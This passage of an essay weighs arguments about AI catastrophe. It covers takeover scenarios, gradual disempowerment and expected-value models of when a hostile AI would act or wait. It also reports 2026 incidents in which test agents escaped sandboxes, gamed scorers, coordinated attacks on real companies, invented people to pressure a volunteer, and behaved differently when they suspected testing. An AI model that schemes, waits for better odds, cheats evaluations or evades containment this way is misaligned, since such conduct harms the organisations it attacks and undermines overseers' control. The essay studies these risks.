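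People could also die in the takeover itself. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on GreaterWrong, suggests that an AI might not want to leave clever enemies alive, or might want to stop people from creating other AIs. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone, a takeover would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would find it harder to win without mass killing. So an AI only just powerful enough to take over might be deadlier than one that could do it easily. But weak AIs might also need human allies, which would give them a reason to kill fewer people.

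Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. His three extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of futures he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of humanity killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Another commenter, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, also puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. These guesses are informal, but they are reasons to doubt that a takeover would almost inevitably kill everyone.

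### Losing control without a fight

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by trading with people and mostly keeping their agreements. People might give up a great deal this way. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the result "gradual disempowerment", in which humans permanently lose influence over the world without any AI rebelling or having overwhelming power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how they trace this loss through the economy, culture and politics.

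1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. Employers who keep their human staff lose business to employers who don't.
2. Companies start to rely on AI for decisions as well. Sotala imagines a company whose AI only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.
3. AI produces most of what people read, watch and listen to, so people have less influence on each other's tastes and opinions.
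4. Governments collect their taxes from automated businesses and replace officials and soldiers with AI. They no longer need their citizens' work, so they have less reason to listen to them.
5. People without economic influence find it hard to defend their political rights, and people without political rights find it hard to regain economic influence. Institutions stop serving them, and they have no way to change this.

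At each step, an AI only has to do a particular job better than the person it replaces. The AIs don't have to plot together, or even know that people are losing control.

The fourth step has a partial precedent in countries that depend on oil revenue. Some political scientists think the governments of these countries are less accountable because they rely less on taxing their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, though Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

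In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related account, which Jedlička also discusses, AI systems manipulate people, weaken security, spread surveillance, disrupt the economy and infringe rights. Society could survive any one of these harms, but together they leave it too weak to recover from the next shock, and it collapses.

The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice it and resist. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts the decline, so society in their scenarios slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money at once, and people who expected AI to make them powerless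 might likewise organise against it years before it could.

People have resisted new technologies with mixed success. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against nuclear power, and a finished power station at Zwentendorf never opened. The English textile workers known as Luddites, who couldn't vote, began smashing machines in 1811, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the machines stayed. Resistance is therefore most likely to work in the early steps, while people still have the influence they need to resist.

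*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on GreaterWrong, also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. It adds that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent. An aligned AI might make better decisions and give people more effective control over their situation, and it could warn them if they were about to give away too much.

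A warning would be enough if one person or one government could act on it alone. But a country that kept people in charge of its factories and army might fall behind one that didn't, so both might keep automating even though neither wanted the result. To stop, they would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it. The objection is therefore a reason to think gradual disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't show that people would always escape it. Jedlička himself doesn't expect a peaceful outcome, since he thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

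### Dangerous knowledge in human hands

Nielsen argues that the debate focuses too much on whether an AI would go rogue, and that the deeper danger is what a superintelligence would discover. The same understanding of nature that lets people cure diseases also lets them build weapons. If AI greatly speeds up science, it may find cheap and simple ways to kill huge numbers of people, which Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin". Making AI obedient doesn't remove this danger, because an obedient AI would give such a recipe to a murderer who asked for it.

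Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial plants, which is partly why only nine countries have them. Other weapons of that power may not all be so hard to make. Suppose ten million people had the means to make one, and one in a million of them wanted to use it. The police would then have to stop all ten attackers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, wanted to kill on a vast scale and had plenty of money and several trained scientists. The attack killed more than a dozen people, but the cult's attempts to use biological weapons failed. This shows how much the need for practical skill used to protect everyone else. Nielsen worries that AI could supply some of that skill, or find a method that requires less of it.

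Several things count against Nielsen's argument. Nobody knows whether recipes this simple exist. Someone would still have to obtain the materials and do the physical work. AI companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, and defenders could use AI to detect attacks and develop treatments. But once people can download a model, they can retrain it to stop refusing. A new treatment also has to reach billions of people, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. And the catastrophe Nielsen describes would require much less of an AI than a takeover would, since the AI would need no plans or resources of its own.

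The table sets out what each outcome would take, starting with the lowest of these thresholds, Sotala's ten million deaths.

| Outcome | Power needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million deaths or more | A major strategic advantage, perhaps from one dangerous ability | Existing defences, and people who can cut the AI off early |
| Mass death caused by people using AI | Knowledge from an AI, and a few people willing and able to use it | Materials, practical skill and the AI's refusal to help |
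| Death of a large share of humanity | A major strategic advantage at the upper end of the range | Causing harm across the world before people contain it |
| Gradual disempowerment | No overwhelming power in any one system, but AIs that do most jobs better than people | Resistance while people still have influence |
| Sudden takeover | A decisive strategic advantage that lasts | Human control of chips, electricity and weapons, and opposition from other AIs |
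| Extinction while people are still in charge | All four of the RAND team's requirements | Isolated survivors, and the AI's need for human maintenance |
| Extinction after a takeover | Secure control, and industry that runs without people | Perhaps only the AI's wish to keep people alive |

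## Whether a limited AI would do only minor harm

An AI with enough power to cause a catastrophe might still do very little harm, because people caught it early or it never tried. So someone can accept that a limited AI could be dangerous and still expect the first failures to be small, giving people time to fix them.

### What would keep the harm small

Commercial flying became safe largely because people learned from crashes. Investigators found out why an aircraft crashed, and manufacturers and airlines made changes before the same fault could kill many more passengers. A hostile AI would make mistakes too, since some of its plans would depend on facts it didn't have. If it failed at something modest, its developers could shut it down, study what it did and warn everyone else.

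But an AI agent, unlike a crack in a wing, might look for a way around the repair. Software can also keep trying with little effort. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of its models scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet during a test and broke into one. The success rate was tiny, but the model still got into a real company's systems.

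When the Center for AI Safety summarised Bengio's argument about rogue AI in its newsletter, a commenter objected that a superhuman AI would have to defeat people who had superhuman or nearly superhuman AI of their own, not just the people of 2023. Another commenter replied that if AI learns to develop better AI, a hostile system might pull far ahead before anyone has comparable defences. The same commenter added that an AI people could trust to defend them might take longer to build, because it would have to be safe as well as capable.

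In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI helped its staff detect the attack and then analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work usually takes days. But the commercial models its staff first tried were no use, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to a model that anyone can download. AI companies could give known defenders wider access, but they would have to arrange it before an attack.

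An AI would also need people to supply its electricity and chips. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would therefore try to preserve humanity, since people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. But it could preserve people without leaving them in charge, and its need for them might not last. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI with robots to do its physical work would no longer need people, and that if it wanted to survive, it would have an incentive to get rid of anyone who could turn it off.

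### Harm that outgrows its cause

In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He apparently didn't mean to do any damage, but the program copied itself far more often than he had expected. By a common estimate it disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had very little power, and he couldn't stop the program once he had released it.

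With anything that spreads, the important number is R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected computers. If R is 0.9, they infect 90 more, those infect 81, and so on:

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

If an AI released a self-spreading program that infected 100 computers, the total harm would depend on R, the average number of computers each infected one goes on to infect. If R is 0.9, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 infections. If R is 2, the twentieth round alone would infect about 100 million computers, unless the program ran out of targets first. The same arithmetic applies to a contagious disease. An AI that could start such an outbreak wouldn't have to keep it going, so the harm could be much larger than any the AI could do directly.

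Defenders also benefit from this arithmetic, because they only have to prevent enough infections to bring R below one. This is how vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everybody. An AI that kept finding new ways to spread could push R up again, but it would have to find them faster than people blocked them.

Amodei thinks AI agents may soon be able to do this kind of damage. In a September 2026 essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is too early to check this forecast. That loss would be less than 1% of the world's annual output, so it wouldn't be a catastrophe unless the botnet also cut off essentials such as food, water and medical care for a long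 time.

### The price of switching it off

Suppose people suspect that an AI is dangerous but aren't sure. Let q be the probability that they're right, H the harm it would do if they left it running, and S the cost of switching it off. Switching it off is worthwhile if

q × H > S, which is the same as q > S / H

Stopping an AI that is only running experiments might cost $100,000. If the AI could do $1 billion of harm, a one in 10,000 suspicion that it will would be enough to justify stopping it. If the same AI handles payments for a large bank and stopping it would cost $300 million, people would need to be at least 30% sure. A warning sign that would end the experiments might therefore not be enough to stop the AI at the bank. The bank's managers might wait until they were more than 30% sure, because they would bear the whole cost of switching the AI off but only part of the harm from leaving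 it on.

Losing widely used software for even a day is expensive. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Officials who suspected an equally widespread AI would have to cause a similar disruption on purpose to shut it down. They could limit the disruption by keeping a backup that works without the AI, but a backup costs money every year and may seem wasteful until someone needs it.

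### When an AI would wait

An AI's own decision about whether to turn against people can be put in similar terms. Let W be the value to the AI of winning, L the value of losing and C the value of continuing to cooperate. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. The AI gains by trying only if this is more than C, or in other words if

p > (C − L) / (W − L)

The units don't matter, only where C lies between L and W, so we can set W to 100.

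| Value of cooperating (C) | Value of losing (L) | AI acts if p is above | Chance of failure at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 60 | −100 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 5 | −100 | 0.525 | 47.5% |

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing is worth 0 and cooperation is worth 60. The AI then has no reason to act until its chance of winning is above 60%. Until then it would behave well, and people couldn't tell from its behaviour whether that would last. If cooperation is worth only 5, the AI would act on a 6% chance, and people would probably see failed attempts early on, which would fit the objection.

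People can raise the threshold by giving an AI more of what it wants, or by making failure worse for it. This prevents an attempt as long as p stays below the threshold. If p rises every year, though, they only postpone the attempt, and it is more likely to succeed when it comes. Bengio similarly says that bargains work only when neither side can defeat the other "with high enough certainty". He thinks such a balance between people and a superintelligence is far from assured.

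The formula assumes that the AI must act now or never, but an AI could also wait for better odds. Suppose winning is worth 100, cooperating is worth 5, and losing is worth 0, and the AI has a 10% chance of winning today but expects a 50% chance next year. Acting today is worth 10. Waiting is worth 50 times the chance that the AI will still be able to act next year, so it should wait if that chance is above 20%. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might therefore act at once and fail, while one that expects to stay in service might wait even though it has little to gain from cooperating.

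All this assumes a rational agent that has stable goals and can estimate its chances fairly well. An AI that wrongly believed it had a 70% chance of success would attack too soon even if cooperation were worth 60. Overconfident AIs would tend to act first, so people might learn little about more careful AIs from early failures. An AI's goals might also change during training or a long task.

### The checkpoints argument

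The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) combines this with similar remarks by other sceptics into what it calls the checkpoints for intervention argument. The paper reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
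2. These include the decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and also the chance to switch it off if it becomes dangerous.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after somebody builds a superintelligence would help much. They expect that it could make money in financial markets, manipulate people and hack into weapons systems without anyone granting it access. It could store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so involved in power grids and banking that people couldn't shut it down without widespread disruption.

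They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, and then agree not to. New AI models sometimes have abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers still understand little about how the models work. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where one of the paper's authors works, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading AI company joined. (OpenAI did pause some training in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a company may stop once something has gone wrong.)

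Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly. They rely on defining superintelligence as far better than people in virtually all domains, but being better at hacking doesn't guarantee success against every well-guarded system, just as a better chess player can lose after starting without a rook. They also divide the checkpoints into those before and after superintelligence, which overlooks the period when an AI is already dangerous but still much easier to stop.

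Even so, the checkpoints argument shows only that people could prevent a disaster, not that they would. Many checkpoints are reassuring only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If there are five checkpoints, each with an even chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five fail in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of cases.

But something like a race between rival governments could weaken all five at once. Suppose there is an even chance of such a race, and that each checkpoint fails 90% of the time if there is a race and 10% of the time if there isn't. Each one still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all five fail is now

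0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

That is about ten times as high as before.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real organisations. All the agents were taking hacking tests, and the testers had left off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

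OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately and without internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they got online and exchanged messages on a shared board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

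The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and passwords. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment gave them access. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the hosting website automatically removed it.

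AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on somebody being alert.

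The objection depends on how soon people notice such things, and that varied a great deal.

| Tester | Unauthorised activity | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Messages between agents from 12 May; attack on Hugging Face mainly from 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic's review on 23 and 24 July |
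| AISI | From 25 to 28 July | A security alarm on 28 July |

AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alarm. At Anthropic, nobody noticed the first break-ins for about three months, and the company began its review only because OpenAI had made its own incident public. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who later had to respond didn't know about the board. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests without understanding what they had seen. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and three days later they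 had breached Hugging Face.

All three organisations changed their practices afterwards. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and now requires automated monitoring of this kind of test. It says the monitoring it used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. After the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of its review, and AISI is restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

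### Cases from the autumn

More cases came to light after August. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case of unauthorised access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test or made up results.

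In October about 40 AI agents probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. The research company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task about one of Epoch AI's mathematics tests and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand account in Russian, adds that when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

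On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. Inc. Russia reports that the lawsuit mentions at least 80 cyber incidents, some involving access to employees' personal data. These are allegations, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety. It has agreed to let four outside research groups study its models and training, though it can withhold some material.

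Two days later OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

People also blamed AI for things it probably didn't do, and such false alarms make it easier to ignore a real one. After outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the evidence points to ordinary faults, including a software bug at the bank and a router installation at the aviation authority.

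### How reassuring the incidents are

The incidents fit the objection fairly well. Nobody has reported any deaths, and the known damage was limited. The testers had also created unusual conditions. OpenAI found that when its models ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, they were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. Some of its agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. At Anthropic, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. The company warns against concluding much from so few cases.

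But these systems broke into real companies even though they were far below superintelligence. Hundreds of them cooperated without anyone telling them to, and one tried to deceive a real person to spread malicious code. The damage stayed small partly because of the agents' goals. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same access and the goal of causing harm could have done much more damage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in November that similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times.

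The agents didn't behave like the rational planner in the choice model. Most of those attacking Hugging Face had already got the right answer to their task by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, so the attack didn't improve their scores. One agent hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A few ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest. We therefore can't use the incidents to estimate how likely success would have to be before a future AI acted.

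The incidents are some evidence of how easily people notice misbehaviour. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to alter their records to fool the scorer. OpenAI still took almost two months from the first sightings to understand what was happening. An AI that was deliberately hiding would probably be harder to catch, and any count of incidents includes only those people have found.

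We would expect to see a series of small, contained incidents whether or not a much larger one is coming, so they shouldn't change anyone's credence in a catastrophe very much. Better evidence for the objection would be such incidents becoming rarer as AI grew more capable. Agents probed Epoch AI's website in October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

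## The argument that catastrophe is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure of a superintelligence would also be the last, so they don't expect a run of small failures to save anyone. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They insist that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't hyperbole, according to Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but say it comes closer than any other text to a standard case for AI doom.

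The title leaves out a condition. The full claim, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, covers any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. It doesn't cover one built in fifty years by some much better method, and it includes no prediction that anyone will build one soon. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who defends the book, says MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that would give researchers time to find better methods.

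"Current techniques" is a loose phrase, though. Harms himself thinks the methods may change fundamentally several times before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the phrase covers all those changes, today's systems are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would be like, and if it doesn't, the claim may never apply to any system that gets built.

### From training to extinction

The argument has four premises.

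1. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended.
2. An AI with other goals would have little reason to leave room for people.
3. A superintelligence that came into conflict with humanity would win.
4. Developers' methods have to work the first time they build an AI that could kill everyone, and present methods won't.

To be 95% sure of the conclusion from this argument, a person has to be nearly 99% sure of each premise on average, assuming the earlier ones hold.

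The claim about training starts from the fact that developers grow an AI instead of designing it. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes the book's account of the process. A large model contains hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have made the correct output more likely, and adjusts it accordingly. After many rounds the model performs well, but no engineer chose what the weights represent, and nobody can read the model's goals from them.

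Good behaviour in training is also compatible with many different goals. Harms quotes an example from the book's online supplement about an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI may come to care about red barns, or it may instead like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks from its owner. Any of these goals would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more capable and had other ways to get what it liked.

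The book's main evidence that this happens is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it gave them a taste for sugar, fat and sex, and their descendants invented ice cream and contraception. Kraus replies that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the AI and change what they're doing. Harms accepts that foresight helps, but points out that the engineers would need to prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet, as condoms didn't when human desires evolved.

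Collier makes a different objection in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. AI companies train their models on human writing, and so far the models' faults have been recognisably human. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps users coming back. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. Nobody intended them to have that goal, but it isn't an alien one. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about AI's values in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand. If he would have reached it either way, it can't depend much on the fact that developers now grow AI.

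There is good evidence that training produces some goals nobody intended. That isn't enough to show that catastrophe is nearly certain, because an AI could have a few unwanted goals and still care about people.

The second premise applies here. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten retells the book's story of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. If it turns out to prefer artificial partners, it kills everyone and talks to those instead. If it prefers strings of nonsense to conversation, it spends eternity receiving nonsense. In each version, the AI gets more of what it wants by using the world's matter and energy for something other than human life. Collier quotes the authors' comparison with people, who don't bother to make sure that the number of stones in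 their homes is prime.

The comparison works for an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. But the fact that few possible goals include human welfare doesn't show that such indifference is likely, because training doesn't choose goals at random. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet a typist usually produces words because typing isn't random either. An AI that cared only slightly about people might also spare them if it had to give up almost nothing to do so, as Greenblatt argued.

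Critics of the book accept the third premise more readily than the others, although a superintelligence would win only if its skill outweighed people's resources. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, for instance, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us. But it objects that the book assumes, without saying so and with little defense, that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly without also giving it long-term goals of its own. If that assumption is false, people could get cures for cancer from a much better version of ChatGPT without ever facing an opponent. The assumption may well be false, but that offers limited comfort, because AI companies are working hard to build agents that pursue goals for hours or days without help.

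### One try

The fourth premise depends on a gap the book describes between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone, so people can study its failures. After it, the AI could kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers have to learn everything before the gap, and all of it has to work afterwards. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and can't bring back for repairs.

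Collier argues that this premise depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden leap from below the human level to far above it. She says the book spends only two sentences on the idea and doesn't defend it. If AI improves gradually instead, she argues, people will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Alexander similarly criticizes the story in the middle of the book, in which a company's AI, Sable, suddenly becomes far cleverer through a new technique for using many chips at once. He says the authors should argue for such a leap if they think it likely, because it is what separates them from more moderate pessimists. If they don't think it likely, he can't see why it is in the story.

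Yudkowsky is right that even if progress is slow, developers must still succeed on the first try. Suppose they release twenty models, each slightly more capable than the last, and the fifteenth is the first that could overthrow humanity. However many years this takes, their safety methods have to work on the fifteenth model without having been tested on one that dangerous. But the fourteenth would be very similar, so tests on it would be informative. An airliner's first flight with passengers is also a first try, and it's usually safe because the manufacturer has flown the same aircraft many times without them.

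Unlike an aircraft, which can't detect whether it has passengers on board, an AI might know whether it could win, and behave well until it could. The AI in the earlier example had no reason to act until its chance of success passed 60%. An AI's behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when progress is gradual.

There is some evidence that AIs act differently when they think people are testing them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the company's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This supports the premise better than any comparison with a space probe does. But the researchers found the problem by looking inside the model, so they can use evidence from before the gap to learn about the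 period after it. It is not known whether such methods will keep working on cleverer models, but that doubt is not enough to show that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### Ice cubes and lottery tickets

The authors respond to this uncertainty by arguing that an outcome can be easy to predict even when its details are not. Their introduction distinguishes "hard calls" from "easy calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted after ten minutes, without knowing where each molecule will be. You can also predict that your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, without knowing which numbers will come up. In the same way, the authors think it is an easy call that a superintelligence would kill us, though they can't say how.

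A simple calculation shows how ignorance about every detail can add up to confidence. Imagine 100 gas molecules in a box, each equally likely to be in the left or the right half. The chance of finding them all on the left is

(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

We don't know where any particular molecule is, but we can be surer that they won't all be on the left than we are of almost anything else. This calculation assumes that each molecule has an even chance of being on either side and moves independently of the others. If the molecules all moved together, the chance of finding them on the left would be one in two.

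Similarly, someone who can't predict a lottery draw can still be confident that a given ticket will lose. If a player has to match six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million possible draws, all equally likely, and one of them wins. Not knowing how a football match will turn out doesn't justify a similar prediction that the home team will lose. The lottery prediction is justified only because so few of the possible draws win and nothing makes a winning draw more likely than any other.

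Yudkowsky and Soares think that survival, too, makes up a tiny share of the possible outcomes, but they can't count those outcomes as one can count the 14 million possible lottery draws. We have no theory of how often a given kind of training produces an AI that would kill everyone, and no earlier superintelligences to count. Developers are also trying, however badly, to ensure that people survive, whereas nobody is trying to keep the ice in the hot water frozen. Catastrophe may still be likely despite these efforts, but the hard part of the argument is showing that they will fail.

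Quirk searched the book for its easy calls and found about a dozen, which don't all deserve the same confidence. It's an easy call that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, since it has beaten stronger players thousands of times. Quirk is also persuaded that artificial minds will eventually exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to, or that it wouldn't serve its makers. Another easy call, from the book's last chapter, is that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose airliner broke up in mid-air over Czechoslovakia in 1972, would die in the crash. Anyone would have predicted that, but she survived, and the authors cite her survival as a reason for hope.

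The book also argues that predicting that everything will be fine is not an easy call. Quirk finds this convincing, and it's hard to disagree. But it is a much more modest claim than the book's title, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% could accept it.

### Small risks that add up

There is another route to near-certainty that doesn't require any single AI to be very dangerous. If people take a small risk often enough, the total becomes large. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p each year and doesn't change. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

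chance of catastrophe within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Risk each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

Harms gives the 63% figure as an example of bad reasoning. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 puts humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence that year at 99%, because that sounds modest. Repeating the guess for every year of the century gives a 63% chance of doom, based on no evidence. A guess of 99.9% would have sounded just as modest and given a 10% chance.

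The formula also holds only if the risks are independent. If a hundred companies train AIs by the same method, and there's a 1% chance that the method has a fatal flaw, then either all hundred AIs are dangerous or none are, so the total risk is 1%. If each AI instead had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 63%. Shared causes made the checkpoints argument less reassuring, but here they lower the total risk, because a single failure is enough for disaster.

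Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there's an even chance that the true yearly risk is 2% and an even chance that it's zero. The average is 1%, but the chance of catastrophe within a century is

0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43

The probability of catastrophe can never rise above 50%, however long we wait. Each year without a catastrophe would also be evidence that we live in the safe world, so a person who survived the century should think the next year less risky than the first.

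Finally, the yearly risk p may fall. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 14%. The total approaches 100% only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Better training methods, stronger defences or a treaty could prevent that. But the yearly risk could also rise as AI becomes more capable and cheaper and more people can build it.

Nuclear war is the obvious comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons from 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46%. So our survival doesn't show that the risk was small or that it will accumulate forever. Quirk says that people who predicted a nuclear catastrophe within decades were right about the danger but underestimated humanity's ability to choose to survive.

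The argument from accumulating risk supports a different conclusion from the book's. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the first superintelligence anyone builds with present methods would be enough to cause catastrophe. Accumulating risk shows only that people can't keep taking the same gamble indefinitely, which is a reason to reduce the risk of each gamble before taking many of them.

### A proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

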